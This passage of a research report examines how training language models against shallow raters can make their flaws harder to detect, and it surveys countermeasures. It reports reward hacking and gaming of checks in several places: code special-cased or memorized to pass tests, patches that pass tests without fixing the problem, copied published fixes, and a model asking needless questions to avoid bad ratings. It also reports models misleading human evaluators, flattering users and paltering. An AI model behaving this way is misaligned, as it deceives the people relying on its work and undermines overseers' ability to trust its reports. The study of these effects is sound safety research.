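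To see what a checker would need to catch such faults, the researchers had a language model audit projects for four kinds of fault. For each kind, it audited 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers had planted some of the faults, including cases where a program trained on its own test data.

| What the auditor could see | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Correct verdicts |
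|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| The paper, the code and a log of the work | 78% | 30% | 74% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. More time would probably have made little difference, because the paper didn't contain the evidence. A human expert in the field might have found some results suspicious, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

Even with the code and logs, false alarms would be a problem. If 100 of 1,000 papers had one of these faults, the auditor would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound papers. Someone would have to investigate all 348 to find the 78. Both the auditor and the systems it checked used 2025 models, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

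### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do the checking that would require an expert's judgment in a report or research paper. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, so it rejects any unsound inference, however long the proof is.

When Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to search it for gaps. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean can't detect that the wrong theorem was written down.

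Suppose mathematicians ask an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly requires only that a number isn't divisible by 2. Lean would then accept a proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers, which is a much easier theorem. In advanced mathematics, it can take an expert to find such a mistake, but the expert has to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

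Most reports don't allow this division of labor. A checker could verify the arithmetic in the bus report, but someone would still have to decide whether it used the right figures and whether it left out anything important.

### Flaws in human research

Retractions give a rough idea of how long serious flaws last in research that people wrote. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical articles in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* and found that the average time from publication to retraction was 33 months. The average was about 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Truncation must account for some of that fall, because later articles had less time in which to be retracted. All of these figures also include any delay between someone detecting a flaw and the journal retracting the article.

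Comparing the 33 months with what is known about AI-invented references would be misleading. According to Columbia Nursing's *nearly 3 000 peer reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026. But many of these papers were only months old, and a single false reference may lead to a correction rather than a retraction. Authors also don't always disclose that they used AI, so researchers can't easily sort papers into AI-written and human-written ones.

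People make mistakes in references too. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) notes that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. But completely invented references were rare before AI-assisted papers became common. Topaz and colleagues found that about one in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one, compared with one in 277 from early 2026. Invented references are therefore a poor basis for comparing how long AI and human flaws last. Misused sources and wrong calculations would be better because both people and AI systems make those mistakes.

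## Whether training against shallow raters makes flaws harder to find

A *shallow rater* is a person or program that judges output with little time, expertise or evidence. Work with an error that raters overlook gets the same reward as correct work, so training against shallow raters could preserve or even increase the flaws they miss.

But correct work passes the check too, so the same training could teach a model to do the job properly. The outcome depends on the task.

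### What the training formula predicts

RLHF usually raises a model's reward while penalizing it for moving far from its original behavior. If training does this perfectly, an output's new probability follows a standard formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the more training changes the model. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the same formula (their β is the inverse of this one) and note that real training programs only approximate it.

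Suppose raters spend two minutes on each piece of work. They approve all correct work, 20% of work with an obvious flaw and 90% of work with a hidden flaw. If the reward is the chance of approval, the rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0.9. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the probability of correct work by e^4 (54.6), of work with an obvious flaw by e^0.8 (2.2), and of work with a hidden flaw by e^3.6 (36.6).

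Suppose a model summarizes apartment leases. Before training, 60% of its summaries are correct, 30% have an obvious flaw, such as leaving out the rent, and 10% have a hidden one, such as misreading a rule about repairs. If training multiplies these shares by about 54.6, 2.2 and 36.6 respectively, and the results are rescaled to total 100%, then 88% of the summaries are correct, 2% have an obvious flaw and 10% have a hidden one.

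Now suppose the model also estimates what companies are worth, which is much harder. Before training, only 1% of its valuations are correct, 74% have an obvious flaw and 25% have a hidden one. After the same training, 5% are correct, 15% have an obvious flaw and 81% have a hidden one (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

| Task | Correct | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Approval rate | Missed-flaw rate |
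|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases, before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 38% |
| Leases, after training | 88% | 2% | 10% | 98% | 79% |
| Valuations, before training | 1% | 74% | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| Valuations, after training | 5% | 15% | 81% | 80% | 79% |

The *missed-flaw rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept. Training doubles this rate on both tasks, although it removes most of the flaws from the lease summaries and almost none from the valuations. The average time to find a flaw also rises by the same amount on both, from about 6 hours to 17 if obvious flaws take one hour to find and hidden ones take 20, as in the earlier 100-flaw example. The tasks differ in the number of hidden flaws, which stays at 10 per 100 lease summaries but rises from 25 to 81 per 100 valuations.

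If a model can learn to produce correct work, training it against shallow raters leaves fewer flaws, nearly all of them hidden. If it can't, its easiest way to earn approval is to replace obvious flaws with hidden ones.

The strength of training also matters. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among outputs with the trait than among those without it. For hidden flaws in the lease summaries, the two averages are 36.6 and 37.1, so the share of summaries with hidden flaws hardly changes. It would rise slightly to 11% under weaker training (β = 1) and fall to 6% under stronger training (β = 0.1). For the valuations, stronger training at first increases the share with hidden flaws, which reaches 90% at β = 0.1. Correct valuations would outnumber those with hidden flaws only if β fell below about 0.03, because they receive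 only slightly more reward.

Two further conditions make training less likely to favor correct work. If raters could never tell work with a hidden flaw from correct work, both would earn a reward of 1, and training would not change the ratio of flawed to correct work. In practice, a model also learns only from the outputs it produces. If 1% of its valuations are correct, a batch of eight attempts contains a correct one only about 8% of the time.

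### A test with timed human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested with real people whether this kind of training makes flaws harder to find. They trained small language models on a reading task and a programming task, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

In the reading task, the model received a passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around fifteen minutes to read. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and the evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

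Wen and colleagues used three reward signals:

- For the reading task, a reward model that predicted people's judgments of similar arguments.
- For the reading task again, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.
- For programming, a reward for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this imitated their usual check.

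The researchers checked which outputs were really correct against answers that several readers chose without a time limit and against the programming benchmark's full tests, which averaged 34 per task.

| Reward signal | Change in approval (points) | Missed-flaw rate before training | Missed-flaw rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
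| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The missed-flaw rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reading reward and by 18.3 points in programming, while correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the general reward.

The missed-flaw rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the rate could have risen just because training corrected the answers to easy questions, leaving errors on harder ones that evaluators were more likely to miss.

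On the reading task, an evaluator who guessed would accept half of the wrong answers. The evaluators accepted slightly fewer than half before the model was trained and clearly more than half afterward, so the model's arguments must have misled them. Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward signal, made more mistakes after training.

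Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model also wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made errors harder to spot by reading. On one task, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, and the evaluator could easily see its error.

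That flaw was hard to find with a handful of simple tests, but the benchmark's full tests would have exposed it within seconds. Training against a shallow check can therefore make a flaw much harder to find with that kind of check without making it harder to find with another.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with full correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their missed-flaw rates rose much less. This is the best evidence in the study that the shallow reward, rather than RLHF itself, caused the problem.

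### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that in the reading task it gave the models only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–89% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

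The reward model received even less: the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. Training could still make the arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

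They then changed the setup for the general reward by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that appeared in the story from those that didn't. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They found no *reward hacking*, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls.

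Another run used the new model and instructions but again left out the text. The model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but the other changes must account for some of the difference from the original result.

The critique also has limits, since Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and had no people judge the outputs. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are still wrong, and nobody measured how often evaluators would accept them. In the lease example, the missed-flaw rate doubles even though training works well. The corrected run shows that a model trained on general ratings can learn to be right more often when it has the information it needs, but not that its remaining errors are easy to find.

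The critique applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique. They say they deliberately designed the reward models to be flawed, to simulate flawed supervision, and never trained or instructed the model to deceive people. They withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long source either. They also point out that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length documents.

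Their point about the reward model is reasonable, since a shallow rater is one who has no time to open the source. But it doesn't justify shortening the passages for the model that had to answer. A rater's lack of time doesn't limit what that model can read, and a developer would normally fix such a problem. The original paper called its method standard and didn't mention the shortened passages. Its reading results are best taken as evidence about tasks a model can't do, like the company valuations, rather than about RLHF in general.

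### Code models rewarded for passing tests

Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. A small set of tests is also a shallow rater, and a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for wrong programs among the examples that developers used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each example because it passed its task's tests. Rajan compared 873 of them with the correct fixes by running both, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. With a second AI reviewer's verdicts included, the estimates range from 6.4% to 10.5%. The rate in another public training set was 5.4%, and no person checked any of these verdicts.

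One wrong fix added special handling for the exact case the test checked. Another removed security checks from a login system, and a third loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. A model trained on these fixes learns from them just as it does from correct ones.

The number of wrong programs that can pass also depends on which model writes them. Rajan asked AI models to write patches that passed a task's tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 22% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did it on 58%. Both models were given the same tests, so a check that is adequate for one model may be too shallow for a newer one.

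Rajan doesn't claim that wrong examples make the trained model worse, and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and found almost no effect. Zhang trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding them for passing either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 100 per task. With the main model, the version trained on the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74).

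The weak tests rewarded some bad code. Zhang examined 2,821 outputs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and judged that about 48% had real bugs. But such outputs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training probably selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ways to fool the tests. This resembles the lease example, where the model improves while the share of hidden flaws stays about the same. Zhang's result may not hold for larger models, longer training or harder tasks.

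The pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their frequency. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied code training with randomly altered test results, and Zhang reports that models tolerated error rates of up to 15% with little loss. Random errors cancel out over many attempts, because a wrong program that passes once will probably fail the next time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with consistent ones by training models on arithmetic with a checker the researchers could control.

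| Checker's errors | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | Rose more slowly but ended about as high as with an accurate checker |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "python" | Fell almost to zero |

With the checker that accepted near misses, the missed-flaw rate rose to almost 100% by about the fiftieth training step. This is the clearest demonstration that training can fill a model's output with the errors its checker overlooks, although the checker was artificial. The model could learn the correct answers, and did so with an accurate checker. But with this checker, near misses earned the same reward as correct answers, so training did little to improve on them.

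Learning to write "python" did more damage than learning to write "Certainly" because models that wrote "python" also produced imitation computer code and made up its result, while models that wrote "Certainly" still did the sum properly. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

Correct solutions are rarer on long tasks, so hidden flaws should be more of a problem there. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked whether those features worked together, as the instructions required.

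Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a compiler. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, though stronger models had smaller gaps.

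The experiment didn't train any models, but the agents revised their code until it passed the visible tests, which puts similar pressure on the result. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it probably comes from ordinary mistakes in combining features. The cause matters less for detection time, because either way the visible tests pass and the flaw surfaces only when somebody uses several features together.

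Some cheating leaves no flaw in the work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes coding agents that found a project's published fix and used it to write their own patch. The patch may be good, but the model earns a reward for looking up answers and may write worse code when there is nothing to look up.

### Ratings from users

People who use a chatbot are often shallow raters, because they ask about things they don't know. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the effects of training a model on ratings of user satisfaction. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating. In tests as a shopping assistant, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. Paltering is especially hard to detect, because a reader who checks each statement will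 find nothing false.

Selecting replies with a single reward model can make the same kind of error more common on some questions and less common on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement with the user's error became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

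In April 2025, OpenAI had this problem with a widely used product. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behavior in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

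Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

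The flaw passed several checks and then surfaced within about three days of general use. Flattery that can pass for good manners in one reply is an obvious pattern across thousands of conversations. But the three days apply only to the change in the model. Someone who followed its bad advice that weekend may have taken far longer to realize the advice was bad, or may never have realized it. It is also unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the change came from the thumbs-up ratings, since the update combined several changes.

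### Why a missed-flaw rate is not a detection time

Wen and colleagues measured how many flaws people miss within a fixed time limit. On the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes and missed 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote after. These results give only one point on the detection curve for each model, which isn't enough to determine the rest of the curve.

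If evaluators find flaws at a constant rate, as in Lijo's model, then the average time to find a flaw rose from 8.2 minutes to 13.6, and evaluators given an hour would find nearly all of them. But evaluators may instead find every flaw they are capable of finding within the first ten minutes, in which case another fifty minutes would reveal no more flaws.

| Wrong programs from | Missed after 10 minutes | Missed after an hour, constant rate | Missed after an hour, nothing more to find |
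|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| Trained model | 47.9% | 1.2% | 47.9% |

If evaluators find flaws at a constant rate, training means they need a few extra minutes per program. If they had already found all the flaws they could, nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs would get past them however long they looked. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

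An evaluator may also reach the correct verdict without finding the flaw, for instance by calling a program wrong because it looks messy. On the reading task, an evaluator who only guessed would reject half the wrong answers. To measure detection time, researchers need to know when somebody identifies the flaw itself.

An experiment could measure this in five steps:

1. Train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with a shallow reward, such as two simple tests, and some with a thorough one, such as the full set. Give every copy all the information it needs to do the tasks, and repeat each kind of training several times.
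2. Collect outputs from these models and from the untrained model, and use an audit deeper than either reward to establish which ones are flawed and where.
3. Give the outputs to checkers in random order, mixed with sound ones, without saying which model wrote them. Let each checker work for up to two hours.
4. Record the minute at which the checker correctly points out the flaw. If the checker gives up or runs out of time, treat the detection time as censored.
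5. Draw a survival curve for each kind of training, and report how many flaws per 100 outputs are still unfound after ten minutes, an hour and two hours.

The count per 100 outputs would show whether training against shallow raters has the good effect of the lease example or the bad effect of the valuations. Comparing only tasks that every model got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, would show whether flaws on the same tasks had become harder to find. Researchers should repeat the checks with different kinds of checkers.

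One more comparison would show whether training teaches a model to hide its errors. Any check leaves the harder flaws behind, even without training, so researchers could have the untrained model attempt each task several times and keep the attempt that the shallow rater scores highest. If flaws in the trained model's work take no longer to find than flaws in these selected attempts, training has probably just favored errors that the model already made, as Zhang suspects. If they take clearly longer, the model has probably learned new ways to get errors past the rater.

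The experiment needn't be very large. If shallow training cut the detection rate by 40%, as the constant-rate calculation implies, a standard formula shows that about 125 found flaws in total would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two models. The experiment would need more flaws if results for the same task or checker tend to be alike. With constant rates, finding 125 flaws would take about 23 hours of checking. If many flaws go unfound for the full two hours, it would take closer to 170 hours, not counting the time spent on sound outputs. For comparison, Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours.

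## Training methods meant to bring flaws to light sooner

In the lease and valuation examples, correct work earned a reward of 1 and work with a hidden flaw earned 0.9. That difference is too small to teach a model much on a hard task. Developers can try to widen it by delaying the rating until a flaw has had consequences, by training the model to write answers that are easier to check, or by describing the judge to the model during training. They can also audit a few outputs in depth and heavily penalize any flaw they find.

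### Rating advice after its consequences

A chatbot that assures a customer that a television has 8K resolution will probably get a good rating, whether or not the claim is true. A rating from the same customer a week later would be more informative, but waiting for it slows training, and it's hard to justify letting people make bad purchases for the sake of training. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model generates what happens next, and the rater gives a verdict only after that. The rest of the training works like ordinary RLHF.

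Liang and colleagues base their case for the method on incentives. An ordinary rater has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the advice influences that guess, so a model can get higher ratings by making people too optimistic. The simulation can leave out the chatbot's claims because it needs only the facts and the customer's decision. A false claim then can't make the outcome look better. They argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, since the chatbot's wording doesn't affect the simulation's mistakes.

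But the chatbot does affect what the customer decides. If a cheap brand lasts ten years in the simulation but not in reality, training will favor recommending that brand.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the simulation can stop early with limited error. They give each step γ times the weight of the step before. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two models by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the total value can't exceed 10, and the maximum error falls from 9 at N = 0 to 3.1 at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50. The error shrinks because distant steps carry so little weight, which also means that a flaw that first does harm at step 60 hardly affects the reward. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation.

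In the main test, a chatbot advised customers who were choosing between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, while the customer needed one particular feature and had to ask about it. An outcome scored −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the customer bought a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any product that had it, divided by the price paid. Language models played both the customers and the raters. The table shows results for Llama 2, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

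| Training | Average satisfaction | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after consequences simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, although at least 71% must have bought a product without the feature they needed. The weaker simulation worked nearly as well as the stronger one, but its task was easy because a list of features shows whether a product has the one a customer needs.

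The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, who chose which questions to ask and received prewritten replies.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

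Ratings collected at delivery couldn't have shown the difference between the two chatbots. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, so it provides little evidence about advice whose effects take months to appear.

Delayed ratings also miss flaws that the consequences don't reveal. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but a chatbot trained on delayed ratings said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought that model and it was suitable, so nothing afterward would show that the advice had cost $180. Customers who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't learn that the chatbot had talked them out of a good product. Liang and colleagues also tried showing raters the full facts about every product, which would expose such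 errors, but nobody has a complete list of facts for most real advice. The work appeared in July 2026 in the findings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

Developers can avoid the errors of a simulation by using real consequences. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on signals from actual use. It reported that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But an edit may stay because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company releases a new version of the model every five hours, which leaves little time for flaws to surface. The model also learned to avoid bad ratings by asking needless questions instead of editing the code, according to the same summary.

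### Making errors easier to spot

Developers can train a model to write answers that people can check quickly, instead of giving raters more time or information. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large model (the prover) solve school math problems and a much smaller model (the verifier) check the solutions.

The training alternates between the verifier and the prover. First the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. Then the prover writes solutions in one of two roles. It is rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct when its role is helpful, and for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct when its role is sneaky. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so it soon learns to reject solutions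 that use the same trick.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether the solutions were clearer to people, giving human judges 45 seconds for each one. Training the prover only to get correct answers had made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did with less heavily trained solutions. After prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. But the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as when training rewarded correctness alone.

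The sneaky prover's errors can become harder to find over successive rounds. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied five by nine and got 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three. In a pilot study, people also caught fewer errors from later rounds. That result is weak because the ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected them.

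The method depends on having a suitable verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool when the two were the same size. The verifier also has to understand the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that the accuracy of an AI verifier's verdicts fell to nearly chance on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. People are less predictable than a program, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that they may misjudge even a prescribed check.

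More capable models don't necessarily write reasoning that is easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how much the written reasoning of 12 models helped weaker models reach the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, but the link was weak, and reasoning from Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the most accurate models, helped the most.

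The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put Kirchner and colleagues' result at about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. They instead train one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. They suggest that the original method may have scored so low partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. About 43% of those solutions had wrong answers, and it isn't known whether the rewriting made the errors easier to see or the wrong answers more convincing.

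Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, measured how easily people find the remaining errors in the work of models that answer questions about images. Five people judged each statement in a large set about images, with 20 seconds for each. Training then penalized the model more for wrong answers on statements that people had judged less accurately. If a is the share of people who judged a statement correctly, the penalty is proportional to 1 − a, so an error on a statement that only 20% got right draws four times the penalty of an error on one that 80% got right. The training program also raises all the penalties when the model makes too many errors on hard statements.

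The researchers then collected 100 false statements from each version of one model and asked ten people to judge them, without saying which version had written each one.

| Version | Errors people detected | Average time per judgment | Model's accuracy on hard-to-check items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds | 32.7% |
| Trained only on correctness | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds | 56.8% |
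| Trained with the added penalty | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds | 65.1% |

Training on correctness alone made the remaining errors harder to find, even though the reward was accurate. This may be the selection effect again, since training that removes mainly obvious errors leaves mostly subtle ones. The added penalty removes more of the subtle errors, so the improvement could have come without clearer writing. With the penalty, overall accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.0%.

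This part of the study used only ten judges and one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The penalty also depends on the question, not on what the model wrote. An absurd answer to a hard question receives the same penalty as a subtly wrong one, and the model receives no extra penalty for making a new kind of subtle error on an easy question.

### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the imperfect judge but describes it to the model in every training example. The model can then learn that flattery works on easily swayed judges, instead of learning to flatter everyone. When people later use the model, its instructions describe a stricter judge than any in its training.

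In one experiment, a user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model said whether it was right. Each judge had a suggestibility score s between 0.5 and 1.5, which the model could see. Correcting a wrong answer scored 1 point and agreeing with it scored s points, so false agreement scored higher only when s was above 1. At the end, the researchers told the model that the judge's suggestibility was zero.

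In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on political answers written from a progressive or conservative point of view, each with a label describing its slant. They then asked the model for answers under the label "unbiased", which hadn't appeared in training. In both experiments, they also trained some models without descriptions and others with randomly assigned descriptions.

| Training | Agreement with wrong sums | Even-handed political answers |
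|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 82.0% |
| No descriptions | 47.9% | 49.8% |
| Random descriptions | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 64.8% |

The random descriptions made almost no difference, so the benefit must come from the content of the correct ones. But three of the nine arithmetic runs failed to learn the pattern. In the political test, the descriptions recovered less than half of the even-handedness lost in the biased training, so a developer who could leave out the biased data would do better. The AI model that graded the results came from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, which may have favored the trained model.

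Neither experiment tested whether the method would help with latent flaws. A developer might label ordinary ratings "two-minute check by a non-specialist" and later ask for work that would satisfy an expert with a week to spare. The model would then have to work out what the expert would object to. In the arithmetic experiment, its task was easier because the less suggestible judges already rewarded honesty more. If all the raters overlook the same flaw, the model has no such pattern to extend. A description also wouldn't help a model that lacks the necessary ability, such as one that can't value companies.

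### Auditing a few outputs in depth

Suppose reviewers still spend two minutes on every output, but experts also audit two in every hundred, chosen at random so that the model can't tell which ones they will check. If the experts find a flaw, the output loses 40 points. Over 100 outputs, correct work earns 100 points from the reviewers, and work with hidden flaws earns 90. If the experts find flaws in both outputs they audit, the flawed work loses 80 points and keeps 10, so the audits widen the advantage of correct work from 10 points to 90.

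In general, the average reward for a flawed output is

a − q · d · P,

where a is the chance that reviewers approve it, q the share of outputs that experts audit, d the chance that an audit finds the flaw and P the penalty. Here that is 0.9 − 0.02 × 1 × 40 = 0.1.

If d is zero, a penalty of any size has no effect. To see how this affects training, suppose one in five of the hidden flaws in the leases and valuations is too deep for the auditors to find, and they find all the rest. The table uses the same formula as before, with β = 0.25.

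| Task and training | Correct | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw that an audit finds | Hidden flaw beyond the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases, before training | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Leases, quick reviews only | 88% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Leases, with audits | 97% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Valuations, before training | 1% | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| Valuations, quick reviews only | 5% | 15% | 65% | 16% |
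| Valuations, with audits | 20% | 2% | 11% | 67% |

The audits remove most of the remaining flaws from the lease summaries. They also quadruple the share of correct valuations, but two-thirds of the valuations now have flaws that the auditors can't find, up from 16% with quick reviews alone. A model that rarely gets valuations right can avoid the penalty most easily by making mistakes that are harder to find.

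An expert can sometimes find more flaws through many short checks than through one deep audit. Suppose a flaw takes 20 hours to find on average, at a constant rate. One 20-hour audit has a 63% chance of finding it, while spending one hour on each of 20 outputs with such flaws would find about one flaw in total. But if the expert must first spend five hours reading a company's accounts before the error is apparent, the one-hour checks will find nothing. A 20-hour audit would still have a 53% chance, if the remaining 15 hours work as before. Deep audits are most useful when finding a flaw requires long preparation or a source the expert wouldn't consult in a quick check.

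Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. If experts audit 2% of outputs, a batch of eight attempts has an 85% chance of having no audits. A larger penalty may not make up for this, because many training programs divide the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is penalized and the other seven earn similar rewards, the penalized attempt ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below the average whether it loses 40 points or 400. Pang and colleagues left out this division because it would have canceled their penalties. They also found that doubling a fixed penalty didn't consistently improve accuracy. Developers may therefore need more frequent audits instead of larger penalties.

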